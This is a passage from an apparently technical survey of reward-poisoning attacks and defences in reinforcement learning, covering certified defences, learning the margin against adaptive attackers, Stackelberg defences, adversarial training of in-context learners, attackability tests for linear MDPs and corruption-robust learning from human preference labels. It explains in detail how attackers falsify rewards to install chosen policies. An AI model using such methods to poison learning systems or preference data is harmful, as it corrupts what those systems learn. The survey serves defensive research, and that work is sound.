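Banihashem and colleagues tested how much the defence depends on exact ties by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5, to every reward. They set the attack margin to 0.1, put no upper limit on the defence margin, and averaged the results over 100 runs.

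One experiment added slight noise to the true rewards before the attack, as if the attacker had an inaccurate copy of them. The attacker then solved the problem exactly for the noisy rewards, so the ties were still exact. The certificate holds for the noisy rewards, and the policy's true score differs from its score under those rewards only by the noise it collects.

In the other experiment, they added the noise after the attack, as if the defender had measured the poisoned rewards imprecisely. The defence still beat the target policy in both environments, but this noise did more damage because the defender no longer recognised all the tight neighbours.

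In the seven-action example, suppose noise changes the observed rewards of actions 1 and 7 from 7 each to 7.1 and 6.9, while action 4 stays at 8. The smallest lead is now 0.9, and only action 1 trails by that amount. The defender mixes actions 1 and 4 and certifies a score of 7.55, but its true score is 6.5. The certificate is therefore invalid, although the defender still does much better than with action 4 alone.

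The obvious remedy is to accept approximate ties by raising the *tolerance* above the default of 0.0001. Banihashem and colleagues also tried a tolerance of 0.1. In the example, a tolerance of 0.3 would put action 7 back in the mixture and restore the true score to 7.33.

The larger tolerance made the defence more robust to noise, but without noise it can lower the score because the defender includes neighbours that the attacker never touched. For example, if one of the other four actions were worth 6.8, a tolerance of 0.3 would add it to the noise-free mix and reduce the score from 7.33 to 7.2. In the experiments, a tolerance of 0.1 equalled the attack margin, so without noise the defender counted every neighbour trailing by up to 0.2 as tight.

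Banihashem and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing the tolerance to future work. The choice would presumably depend on how precisely the defender can estimate the leads. In the chain, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each reward moves the lead over the tight neighbour by about 0.07, which is most of the margin. More data would help, but a site where about half of visits bring one click and the rest bring none would need some 50 million visits per action to reduce the typical error in the difference between two actions to the default tolerance.

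### An attacker who pays for a larger margin

A more serious objection is that the attacker can choose the margin with the defence in mind. An attacker can get the target policy adopted by using a margin slightly larger than whatever ε_D the defender picks. Banihashem and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a larger margin requires a larger change to the rewards, so a strategic attacker has to weigh the cost, and that the defender should take it into account when choosing ε_D.

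The strength of this reply depends on how fast the attacker's cost grows with the margin. In the seven-action example with a defence margin of 2, the attacker needs a margin just above 2. The smallest attack then lowers the rewards of actions 1 and 7 to about 6.67 and raises the reward of action 4 to about 8.67, provided the other four rewards are below 6.67. This increases the length of the change by 13%, from 6.16 to 6.98, and reduces the defender's true score from 7.33 to 3. An attacker capable of the original attack can probably carry out this one too.

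The defender can respond by raising ε_D. This forces the attacker to make a still larger change, but the defender then also reacts to larger leads in clean rewards. The best defence margin therefore depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker, what it costs, and how often attacks happen. Banihashem and colleagues left the analysis of this game to later work.

Hard limits on the rewards would help the defender more than the attacker's rising cost does. If the attacker can't push any reward above a known maximum without being noticed, the attacker's margin is limited too, and no attack can exceed a defence margin set at that limit. The defender would still have to accept the false alarms.

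### Known transitions and small tasks

The defence also assumes that the defender has an accurate model of the transition probabilities and can list every state and action. The defender computes each neighbour's lead from the occupancy measures, so an error in the transition probabilities shifts the leads and breaks the ties, as noise does, even if the defender observes R̂ perfectly.

Banihashem and colleagues expect the defence to be feasible at any task size where the attack is feasible, because the two problems are about equally large. That holds for an attacker who computes the smallest change exactly. In a large task, an attacker may settle for an approximate solution, which can succeed without leaving exact ties. When a neural network has to replace the table, Banihashem and colleagues consider even the right form of the attack an open question, though they expect maximising the worst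 case to remain useful.

Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) provide some support for this in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*. They studied the same kind of contest between a defender who picks a policy and an adversary who picks the true reward, and proved that it has a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices that neither side can improve on alone. The order of moves therefore doesn't matter, and the defender's best guarantee equals the best score it could get if it knew the worst reward function in advance.

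In the seven-action example, the worst plausible case for a defender who knows the true rewards is that actions 1, 4 and 7 are each worth exactly 22/3. That defender can get at most 22/3 in this case. A defender who doesn't know the true rewards can guarantee the same amount by playing the equal mix, so this case and the equal mix form an equilibrium.

The proof shows that a continuous path of policies connects any two policies, and that no policy on the path scores lower than the worse of the two. The same path works for every reward function. Zeng and colleagues extended this property from tabular policies to policies represented by a class of large neural networks. However, knowing that an equilibrium exists does not give a defender an algorithm for finding it, and a defender with such a network would still have to work out which true rewards are plausible.

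## Repeated encounters with an attacker that adapts

Banihashem and colleagues left open how a defender should set its margin when the attacker reacts to that choice. Nika and colleagues let the two sides meet many times, so the defender can learn from experience. A news site that retrains every night on the day's log is in a similar position if it later learns how well each night's policy really served its readers.

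### One round of the game

The states, actions and transition probabilities never change, but every round has its own true reward function R_t, with entries between 0 and 1. A round has four steps:

1. The attacker picks an attack margin and the defender picks a parameter θ_t, neither seeing the other's choice. In the experiments, θ_t is the defender's guess at the margin.
2. The attacker sees R_t and turns it into the observed reward R̂_t.
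3. The defender sees R̂_t and computes a policy from R̂_t and θ_t.
4. The defender learns the true score of this policy. The attacker learns the policy, θ_t and the probabilities with which the defender chose θ_t.

The attacker has no budget limit. Nika and colleagues assume that it uses a *no-regret* algorithm, meaning that its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The defender has a large advantage over its counterpart in the single-attack setting, because the true score in step 4 gives it feedback that the attacker can't falsify.

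Write π(R̂_t, θ) for the policy that the defence computes, and ρ_t for the true score in round t. The defender's regret over T rounds is

max over θ of Σ ρ_t(π(R̂_t, θ)) − expected value of Σ ρ_t(π(R̂_t, θ_t)).

Regret measures how much worse the defender does than one who uses the same defence but knows from the start which single parameter will do best overall. Low regret doesn't guarantee a high score. If each parameter worked against only one margin and the attacker drew from 20 margins at random, even the best fixed parameter would fail in about 95% of rounds.

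The formula also keeps the attacker's past moves fixed, although an adaptive attacker would have reacted to a different θ. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning for this reason. They propose *policy regret*, which compares what the learner earned with what a fixed choice would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that choice. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent, since an opponent may punish the learner forever for its first move. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of past moves, a learner can keep its policy regret over T rounds to order T^(2/3) by repeating each choice for a block of rounds.

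The two measures can conflict. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) describe a game in which the reward depends on the player's previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If they differed, any action earns 0. Never switching is the best plan, yet its ordinary regret is ½ per round, because a switch in any single round would have earned 1. They also proved that the conflict disappears in a fixed game if both players use no-regret algorithms whose choices change slowly. That result is encouraging for a defender facing the attacker assumed here, but it doesn't cover the defender's game, where the true rewards change every round.

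### Learning the parameter with Exp3

Choosing among K parameters and seeing only the score of the chosen one is a bandit problem. Nika and colleagues use Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that makes no assumption about how the scores arise. It gives each parameter a weight w(θ), initially 1, and chooses θ with probability

p(θ) = (1 − κ) w(θ)/Σw + κ/K,

where κ is a small learning rate. The second term ensures that the defender keeps trying every parameter. After a round with true score ρ, Exp3 multiplies the chosen parameter's weight by exp(κρ/(K p(θ))) and leaves the others alone. Dividing by p(θ) corrects for how seldom the defender tries a parameter.

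With 20 parameters and 10,000 rounds, the recommended κ is about 0.059. If the first parameter tried had a 0.05 probability of being chosen and earns 0.6, its estimated score is 0.6/0.05 = 12, and its weight rises by 3.6%. The estimate is far too high for that round, but it is right on average, since it would be 0 the 95% of the time that the parameter isn't chosen.

Exp3 keeps the regret to order √(TK ln K), whatever the attacker does. Nika and colleagues also give a lower bound of order √(TK). In their example, the attack always produces the same observed table, so R̂_t carries no information. Choosing a parameter then amounts to betting on one of several coins, one of which is slightly better than the rest, and the defender needs most of the T rounds to find it. (The printed example has only two actions, which is enough for the √T. The factor √K requires a separate action for each parameter.)

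The √T remains even with more feedback. Suppose the defender learns R_t in full after each round, action 1 always gives a reward of ½, and action 2 gives 0 or 1 on a coin toss. Every strategy earns T/2 on average. But over 10,000 rounds, whichever action turns out better earns, on average, about 20 more than 5,000 by luck, and this excess grows with √T.

### Faster rates when rewards are random

Nika and colleagues claim much lower regret if the true rewards are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This requires the defender to learn both R_t and the attacker's probabilities for choosing each margin at the end of every round. The defender can then work out how every parameter would have fared against every margin, average these results over past rounds, and shift probability towards parameters that do well against the attacker's latest strategy. Regret is also measured against an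 easier benchmark, the strategy that is best on average rather than the one that happened to do best.

The stated regret over T rounds is of order log T if the attacker's margin is fixed, T^(1/4) if the attacker uses Hedge, a standard no-regret algorithm, and T^(1/3) for a class of faster-learning attackers. Ignoring constants, these are about 9, 10 and 22 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 100 for √T.

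However, these rates can't hold for every reward distribution. Suppose the margin is fixed and two parameters differ in average true score by 1/√T, which is 0.01 over 10,000 rounds. If the scores are as noisy as coin tosses, the defender can't reliably tell which parameter is better within T rounds, even with full feedback. It therefore loses on the order of √T either when the first parameter is better, when the second is, or in both cases.

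The proof fails at the step that replaces the unknown average losses with estimates that are deliberately a little too high. This step adds the same amount to every estimate, so that amount cancels when the proof compares two strategies, and the remaining estimation errors can add up to order √T. Fast rates are still plausible when one parameter is clearly better than the rest. The proof also sets the attacker's learning rate to a convenient value, which a real attacker need not use.

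### What happens to less informed defenders

Nika and colleagues show that a defender who ignores the suspicious log and learns only from true feedback can fail even when nobody attacks. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, and a coin toss decides in each round which action has reward 1 and which has reward 0. A defender who reads the (clean) log gets a reward of 1 every round. A defender who knows only past rounds gets ½ on average, which is a regret of T/2 over T rounds. The same holds against an adaptive attacker, who may choose not to attack.

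The example depends on true rewards that change unpredictably. If R_t were the same in every round, the defender could ignore the log and still find the best policy from the true scores.

Another defender reads the log and remembers past rewards but doesn't know which attack model is in use. In an example with three actions, the true rewards are either (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with equal probability. The attacker uses a different attack model for each true table, and both produce the observed table (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A defender who is told the attack model can infer the true table and earn 0.7.

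Without that information, Nika and colleagues have the defender toss a coin between actions 1 and 3, which earns 0.55 per round and gives a regret of 0.15T (misprinted as 0.55T). Always taking action 1 would earn 0.6 per round and reduce the regret to 0.1T, so their conclusion still stands. But in this example, being told the attack model is equivalent to being told the true rewards, which no real defender is. The proof shows that the information is valuable, but it doesn't establish that a defender without it must do badly.

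### Twenty parameters against 512 policies

The main experiment uses the Navigation environment, which has nine states and two actions. Both sides choose from 20 margins, from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The attacker's cost function weights the size of the reward change by only 0.01, so large changes are barely penalized. A comparison learner does not use R̂_t and runs Exp3 directly on the 2⁹ = 512 deterministic policies.

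Over 10,000 rounds, regret grew steadily for a learner without a defence and for one that always guessed a margin of 0.5. Regret began to level off only late in the run for the learner choosing among 512 policies, and much sooner for the one choosing among 20 parameters.

The theory predicts a gap of this kind. With its constant included, the Exp3 bound is about 2,030 for 20 choices. For 512 choices it is about 14,800, which is uninformative because regret over 10,000 rounds of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 10,000. Reaching the same bound per round takes 53 times as many rounds with 512 choices as with 20. Nika and colleagues didn't try the direct approach in the grid world, which has 4¹⁸, or about 69 billion, policies. They left it out of the seven-action example for the opposite reason, that having so few policies would have given it the advantage.

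### Why overestimating the margin hurts here

In Navigation, Nika and colleagues found that guessing too high a margin led to a worse policy than guessing correctly. According to Banihashem and colleagues, overestimating does no harm once the rewards are poisoned. Both are right about their own defence, because the two defences impose different constraints on the possible true rewards R:

- Banihashem and colleagues require that a minimal attack on R with *some* margin between 0 and ε_D produces R̂.
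- Nika and colleagues require that a minimal attack on R with a margin of *exactly* θ produces R̂.

A defender given an upper limit on the margin can calculate the real margin from the observed table. If the defender instead assumes an exact value that is too high, no R satisfies the constraint, because some neighbour policy trails by less than θ.

In the seven-action example, the real margin is 1, but the defender assumes a margin of 2. Action 3 has an observed reward of 6, which is 2 less than action 4's.

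| How the defender uses the 2 | Mix of actions | True score |
|---|---|---|
| As an upper limit | 1, 4 and 7 | 7.33 |
| Only rivals trailing by exactly 2 count as tight | 3 and 4 | 4.5 |
| All rivals trailing by up to 2 count as tight | 1, 3, 4 and 7 | 7 |

With a guess of 1.5, the rule in the middle row would find no tight rival and adopt action 4, whose true score is 3.

The rule in the last row may be closest to what the experiments used. Nika and colleagues report that guesses above the real margin worked well in the seven-action task. This is consistent with that rule, because no guess there exceeded 0.95 and action 3 always trails by at least 1.33, so a high guess adds no unnecessary rival. In the navigation task, neighbours may trail by less.

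This also makes the experiments weaker evidence for learning the margin. A defender who used 0.95 as an upper limit could read off the margin in every poisoned round without learning it. Nika and colleagues compared Exp3 only with a fixed guess of 0.5. Learning would matter more for defences whose best setting isn't visible in the data, such as the threshold of an outlier filter. Nika and colleagues' regret bound for Exp3 also covers those defences.

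### Solving the game in advance

A defender who can't run thousands of rounds of trial and error could instead work out the attacker's best response beforehand. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for an attacker who can change the state, what the learner observes, the action it takes or the reward it receives. In each situation, the attacker can make only the changes on a known list, for example because others would trigger an alarm.

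If the learner's policy is fixed, finding the best attack means solving an ordinary MDP. Its states record what has happened so far in the current step, and its actions are the permitted changes. If the rewards take finitely many values, this MDP is only polynomially larger than the original task, so standard planning methods find the best attack efficiently. The attacker may want to do as much damage as possible or to make the learner imitate a target policy.

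The defender commits to a policy π, knowing that the attacker will respond with the attack ν that serves its own goal best:

maximise over π the minimum of V(π, ν) over all best responses ν,

where V is the learner's expected total reward. This is a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side moves first and the other sees the move. Nika and colleagues name this version of their own game as future work.

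Finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. Planning with incomplete observations is already hard, and an attacker allowed only one falsification per state can reproduce any such problem. If the attacker can't falsify observations and the task has a fixed number of steps, finding an optimal defence takes polynomial time. The defender starts from the last step and works backwards. At each step, it works out the attacker's best response to each action and keeps the action with the best outcome. Randomising doesn't help the defender, because the attacker sees each action before responding.

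In a test on a 10-by-10 grid with lava, the attacker could interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary best policy had a value of 3. Falsifying observations lowered this to −100, and changing actions lowered it to −160. The defence policy went between the two regions and kept the value of 3. McMahan and colleagues didn't test an attack on rewards.

Their result is of limited use against poisoned rewards. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, the defender's payoff is the reward it receives after tampering. That is appropriate if the attacker steals part of a payment, but on the headline site it would count fake clicks on bait as a gain. The planning method also assumes that the defender knows the true reward function, so there is nothing to recover. Under these assumptions, the defender gets an exact guarantee against every attack on the permitted list, including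 combinations of reward and action attacks that the other defences don't consider. If the list is too long, even the best defence may be poor, so McMahan and colleagues stress better detection as a way to shorten it.

### Training a learner against its attackers

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train a neural network to cope with the attack rather than analysing it. They start from the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small network of the type used in language models. It reads a history of states, actions and rewards from a new task and predicts the best action. Its parameters stay fixed during the task, so it learns only *in context*, from the growing history. An attacker who falsifies rewards in that history can therefore mislead it even after training has ended.

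At each step, with probability η and independently of what happens, the attacker's value replaces the true reward. The attacker chooses the value but not the step, so it can't concentrate on a rare action as the attacker of the headline log could. A penalty discourages it from shifting rewards by more than a set budget.

Training covers 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learn to lower the network's true reward, while the network learns to predict the best action from the poisoned history. In the main test, each task lasts 500 steps and has five actions with average rewards between 0 and 1. With η = 0.4 and a budget of 3, an attacker can move one action's observed average by 1.2, enough to reverse any ranking. The network may still succeed because 60% of the rewards are genuine, and it can learn what typical tasks and attacks look like.

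The table shows the total regret in true reward. Choosing actions at random would lose about 167.

| Learner | Attacker trained against it | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT with adversarial training | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Robust Thompson sampling | 92.5 | 33.9 | 10.2 |
| UCB | 88.1 | 38.1 | 16.0 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

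Thompson sampling is another standard bandit algorithm. The algorithm in the last row discards each action's highest and lowest rewards before averaging the rest. Sasnauskas and colleagues tuned both robust versions because the recommended settings performed worse. They left out several algorithms that have proven guarantees but no practical implementation.

Adversarial training greatly reduces the damage from trained attackers, but the adversarially trained network has the highest regret of all six under the random attack. Its performance also depends on the kind of attacker it trained with. Against an attacker that watches the history and adapts, a network trained on non-adaptive attackers had a regret of 88.1, no better than UCB with trimmed averages at 85.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced that regret to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3.

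The advantage was smaller in a task with several states, a 5-by-5 grid with one goal worth 1 per step and another worth 2. The adversarially trained network collected a reward of 242 and natural policy gradient, a conventional method, collected 229 against attackers trained to target them. But natural policy gradient first needed 100 episodes of practice in each new grid, while the network adapted within one episode. Without an attack, adversarial training reduced the network's reward from 307 to 267.

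The training requires clean tasks and an oracle that supplies the best action in each. When the second-best action replaced the best one in 30% of the training steps, regret in the five-action test rose from 24.2 to 41.2. Sasnauskas and colleagues argue that if training reached an equilibrium between the network and the attackers, and the data still distinguished good actions from bad, the network would choose actions based on correct inferences about the true rewards given the corruption. They haven't proved that training reaches this equilibrium, so the network has no regret bound or guaranteed minimum score.

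## Environments that cannot be poisoned cheaply

Ma and colleagues showed that an attacker who can set every entry of a reward table separately can install any policy. Large tasks have too many states for a table, so a learner usually describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its *features*, and estimates rewards from those. Pairs with related features get related estimates, so an attacker who lowers one estimate also changes others. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues worked out when this prevents an attacker from installing a chosen policy with little total change to the rewards.

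### Three headlines on one line

Suppose the news site now treats every visit alike, whatever happened before, and chooses among three headlines. It gives each headline a bait score of 0 (plain), ½ (mild) or 1 (full) and estimates the average clicks per visit as A + B × (bait score). The true values are A = 0.4 and B = 0.2, so the headlines average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 clicks per visit.

The mild headline's features are the average of the other two headlines', so its estimated reward is always the average of theirs. An average can't exceed both numbers, so no choice of A and B makes the mild headline strictly best. An attacker can at most create a three-way tie.

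Even if the attacker reports zero clicks for the other two headlines, their estimates must add up to about 1 as long as the site mostly shows the mild headline and records its true 0.5 clicks. At least one of the two estimates is therefore about 0.5 or higher. The site keeps returning to that headline, and the attacker has to falsify its clicks each time.

An attacker can, however, make the plain headline win without changing the clicks reported for it. If the attacker reports 0.2 clicks for the mild headline and 0 for the full one, the three click values fit a straight line and the plain headline wins by 0.2.

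The mild headline also loses its protection if the site gives each headline its own feature. The attacker can then report zero clicks for the other two and leave the mild one at 0.5. Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) found in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* that bandits with separate features for each action can always be attacked this way with small total changes to the rewards.

### The convex test

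In a *linear MDP*, the setting of *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019), transitions depend on the features in the same way as rewards. Each episode has H steps, and each state-action pair has a vector φ(s, a) of d features, with length at most 1. At step h,

r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩ and P_h(s′ | s, a) = Σ_i φ_i(s, a) P_h^(i)(s′).

The vector θ_h contains the reward parameters, and the P_h^(i) are d fixed probability distributions over next states, mixed using the features as weights. The long-run action values of any policy are then also linear in the features, so the learner can estimate them by regression. A tabular environment is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

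The learner plays T episodes while the attacker watches and changes rewards. The size of an attack is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. An environment is *attackable* for a target policy π† if, against any no-regret learner, some attack whose size grows more slowly than T makes the learner follow π† in all but a vanishing share of episodes. Otherwise, the environment is *intrinsically robust* for that target.

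To find out which is the case, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for poisoned parameters θ†_1, …, θ†_H that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to

1. Q†_h(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†_h(s, a) + ε for every other action a;
2. ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ†_h⟩ = ⟨φ(s, π†(s)), θ_h⟩;
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d.

The first two constraints apply at every step, in every state that π† can reach at that step. Under the poisoned rewards, Q† is the long-run value of taking an action and then following π†. The environment is attackable exactly when the best margin, ε*, is positive.

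The first constraint requires the target action to have the highest value at every state on the target policy's path. The second forbids any change to the rewards on that path, because the attacker would have to repeat it in almost every episode, making the total corruption proportional to T. The third keeps the poisoned rewards on the same scale as ordinary ones. Since the target policy is fixed, its action values are linear in the parameters, and standard software can solve the problem.

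For the mild headline, ε* is exactly zero. Wang and colleagues give an example where ε* is negative. Three actions have features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the attacker wants the first, whose true reward is 1. The other two have average features of (0, 2), twice the target's, so their rewards average 2 under any parameters that keep the target's reward at 1. At least one of them must therefore beat the target by 1 or more, which makes the best margin −1. Without the third action, the attack would be cheap, because the parameters (−2, 1) would lower the second action's reward to 0 and leave the target's at 1.

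The test is more useful to a designer than to someone who suspects an attack. The best policy under the true rewards always has a margin of zero or more, because leaving the rewards alone satisfies every constraint. A positive margin for the learner's current policy therefore doesn't suggest that an attacker installed it. A designer who knows which policies would be harmful, and what true reward each would earn, can check them one at a time in advance.

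### Why the sign of the margin matters

If ε* is positive, the attacker reports rewards computed from θ† whenever the learner leaves the target policy's path, and reports the true rewards otherwise. The learner then appears to be in an ordinary linear MDP where each departure loses at least ε*. Its number of departures is at most its regret divided by ε*, and each costs the attacker a bounded amount. The total cost therefore grows more slowly than T. (The programme sets no margin in states that the target policy never visits, so the attack must also keep the learner from finding attractive actions there.)

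The amount of poisoning an attack requires may grow slowly and still be large. Over a million visits, a learner with a regret of 1,000 departs at most 5,000 times if the margin is 0.2, but could depart 100,000 times if it is 0.01. Suppose the mild headline has a small third feature, 0.01, that the other two lack. Its features are then no longer an exact average of theirs, and ε* rises from zero to about 0.01. The site then counts as attackable, although the attack may still require a lot of poisoning for a long time.

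For negative ε*, the proof needs one no-regret learner that no cheap attack can defeat. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose a cheap attack did succeed against it:

- The learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode and mostly see true rewards, so its estimates on that path would approach the truth.
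- It would choose the target actions only if their estimates plus bonuses were the highest, and the bonuses on the path shrink towards zero.
- In the limit, its estimates would therefore give parameters that satisfy the constraints with a margin of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*.

The proof uses a version of LSVI-UCB in which the regularisation, normally constant, grows with the square root of the number of episodes. This keeps the estimated parameters within bounds. The algorithm's average regret still tends to zero, but the bound on its total regret is of order T^(3/4), worse than the √T of the best algorithms.

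When ε* is exactly zero, as for the mild headline, the argument covers only attacks of the programme's form, with fixed linear rewards and no changes on the target's path. For single-step tasks, Wang and colleagues prove the stronger result that LinUCB, the bandit counterpart of LSVI-UCB, resists every attack that makes only a small total change to the rewards when ε* is zero or negative.

Even then, robustness means only that some no-regret learner resists the attack. A site that ignores bait scores and keeps a separate average for each headline also has low regret, but it lacks this resistance. The protection therefore depends on how the learner uses the features as well as on the environment. It also depends on the linear model being right. If readers came to like mild headlines best, a site that fits a straight line could never learn this, even without an attacker.

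### Limits on rewards in a table

When every state-action pair has its own feature, a limit on the size of rewards can still block an attack. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two states and two-step episodes. Staying earns 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and moving to the other state always earns 1. The attacker wants the learner to always stay, but must keep all rewards between 0 and 1 and can't change the rewards for staying.

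From state 1, staying twice earns 0.5. Moving first and then staying in state 2 earns at least 0.6, because the attacker can lower the reward for moving to 0 but must leave the 0.6 for staying unchanged. The target policy falls short by 0.1.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report the same margin of −0.1 from their programme. This result requires replacing the looser third constraint with the 0-to-1 range, because the looser constraint would let the attacker succeed by reporting −1 for moving. Some episodes must also start in state 2, because otherwise the target policy would never visit that state and the second constraint would not protect the reward there.

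An attacker with a larger budget could raise the reward for staying in state 1 to just above 0.3. This takes slightly more than 0.1 from the budget in each episode that starts there, or more than 100,000 over a million such episodes.

Rangi and colleagues also show that the protection disappears when the attacker has more power. If rewards can take any value, the attacker can get the learner to adopt any policy at an attack cost of order √T, by making each departure from that policy look bad enough to outweigh all later gains. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, an attack cost of the same order is enough when the attacker can also replace the learner's actions. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. Neither attack requires prior knowledge of the environment.

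Zhang and colleagues, whose certificate for Q-learning limits each change to δ, set no limit on the total. For a given target policy, let G be the largest amount by which the target action's true long-run value falls below the best action's in any state. They proved that

- the attack fails if δ is below (1 − γ)G/2;
- some attack succeeds if δ is above (1 + γ)G/2.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the upper threshold is 19 times the lower one. In a chain of five states, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132. Attacks limited to 0.1, which is below the upper threshold, still succeeded in simulations, so reaching that threshold is sufficient for an attack to succeed but not necessary.

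One attack by Zhang and colleagues achieves a margin of 2(δ − δ₃)/(1 + γ), where δ₃ is this upper threshold. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues present the threshold as a special case of their test and give this margin as the best possible. It can't be, since it would be negative at δ = 0.1, where other attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' attack also changes rewards on the target policy's own path, so it violates the second constraint and its total cost grows in proportion to T.

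### Attackers who have to learn the environment

The convex test uses the true rewards on the target's path, which an outside attacker may not know. Wang and colleagues describe a two-stage attack for this case. For about √T rounds, the attacker makes the target action look best so that the learner chooses it often, and records its true rewards. The attacker then runs the test with the estimated reward and, if the margin is positive, switches to the attack that requires little total change to the rewards. Against LinUCB, the total change over both stages is of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 over a million rounds if we ignore constants and logarithms.

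Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the two-stage attack to linear MDPs, and the amount of poisoning it needs is of the same order in T. Their guarantee requires further assumptions about the learner and the states it can reach. If their procedure finds no attack, a different attack may still exist.

A learner that tests for changes in the reward distribution could notice the switch between stages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave attacks on such a learner to future work.

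### Tests with learned features

Few practical tasks come with features that make them linear. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore learned the features with a method by Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*, which trains neural networks to tell real transitions from random ones. They applied it to four simulated tasks and chose a target behaviour for each:

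- in Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot should run backwards instead of forwards;
- in MountainCar, a car should climb the wrong hill;
- in Pendulum, the pendulum should stay at 90 degrees instead of upright;
- in FrozenLake, an agent on a grid should not reach its goal.

Each training run produced different features, so the same task was sometimes attackable and sometimes robust. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues repeated the training until they had 100 attackable and 100 robust versions of every task. They then attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of its features and parameters.

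They judged the outcome by whether the attacker's cumulative cost levelled off relative to a straight line fitted to the first 500 measurements, and by whether the learner ended up with the target behaviour. The table shows how often each result agreed with the prediction.

| Task | Attackable: cost | Attackable: behaviour | Robust: cost | Robust: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
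| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |

The results for attackable versions are more convincing, because one successful attack confirms the prediction. For robust versions, this attack's failure doesn't rule out a different attack that needs little poisoning. In 7% to 12% of the robust versions, the learner still adopted the target behaviour.

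One task can receive both labels, so the label describes the learned features rather than the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantee applies to the learned linear version and may not hold for the original environment, which is often non-linear.

They also tested how errors in the inputs affect the sign of ε*, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten features. When ε* was more than 0.1 away from zero, classification by sign was right at least 98% of the time despite noise in the reward parameters. Closer to zero, accuracy fell from 98% without noise to 60% when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2. Errors in the transition probabilities never changed the sign, but even small errors in the features often did. A defender with learned features therefore has little reason to trust an ε* only slightly below zero.

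## Learning a reward when a known fraction of the data is corrupted

For language models, rewards mostly come from comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers. A defender who learns a reward function from such data may not know how far any single reward is off, but may be able to put an upper bound on the share of data points that an attacker has altered. This share is the *corruption fraction* η. The attacker can read the whole dataset before choosing which points to alter.

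### An error that more data can't remove

The *Bradley–Terry model* links comparisons to rewards. The probability that a person prefers option A to option B is the logistic function of the reward gap g = r(A) − r(B):

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)), and therefore g = ln(p/(1 − p)).

People choose A half the time when the reward gap is 0, 73% of the time when it is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. Comparisons reveal only these gaps, not the rewards themselves.

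Suppose 60% of the labels favour A, which suggests a reward gap of 0.41. If an attacker may have altered 5% of the labels, the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 65%, and the gap anywhere from 0.20 to 0.62. Any single estimate of the gap could therefore be off by at least 0.21. Collecting a million labels instead of a thousand cuts the random error in the rate from about 1.5 percentage points to 0.05, but it doesn't narrow these ranges, because the attacker can alter 5% of the larger dataset too. If the attacker may have altered 10% of the labels, the true rate could be 50% and the gap zero, so the defender no longer knows that A is better.

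Small errors in the rate matter more when people nearly agree. An error in a rate near p produces an error in the reward gap about κ = 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large, where κ is 4.2 at 60% and 21 at 95%. With an observed rate of 95% and an η of 4%, the gap could be anything from 2.3 to 4.6. For a gap g, κ equals 2 + e^g + e^(−g), so the worst-case κ grows exponentially with the largest gap the defender has to allow for.

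The attacker can also concentrate on one comparison, as with rarely logged visits on the headline site. If only a tenth of the labels compare A with B, an attacker who can corrupt 5% of the whole dataset can alter half of those labels. The observed 60% is then compatible with any true rate from 10% to 100%.

### Fitting the reward to the most plausible labels

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study learners that can't collect new data. Each data point is a pair of H-step trajectories and a label marking the preferred one, and the attacker can alter both the trajectories and the labels. The environment is a linear MDP, so a vector θ* with d numbers per step determines the true rewards.

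They estimate θ* by *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which looks for the parameters that best explain some subset containing a share 1 − η of the data. Solving this exactly is hard in general, so their algorithm alternates between keeping the points that are most likely under the current parameters and refitting the parameters to those points, until the fit barely improves. Since the trajectories may be corrupted too, the algorithm first rescales their features and filters out extreme points.

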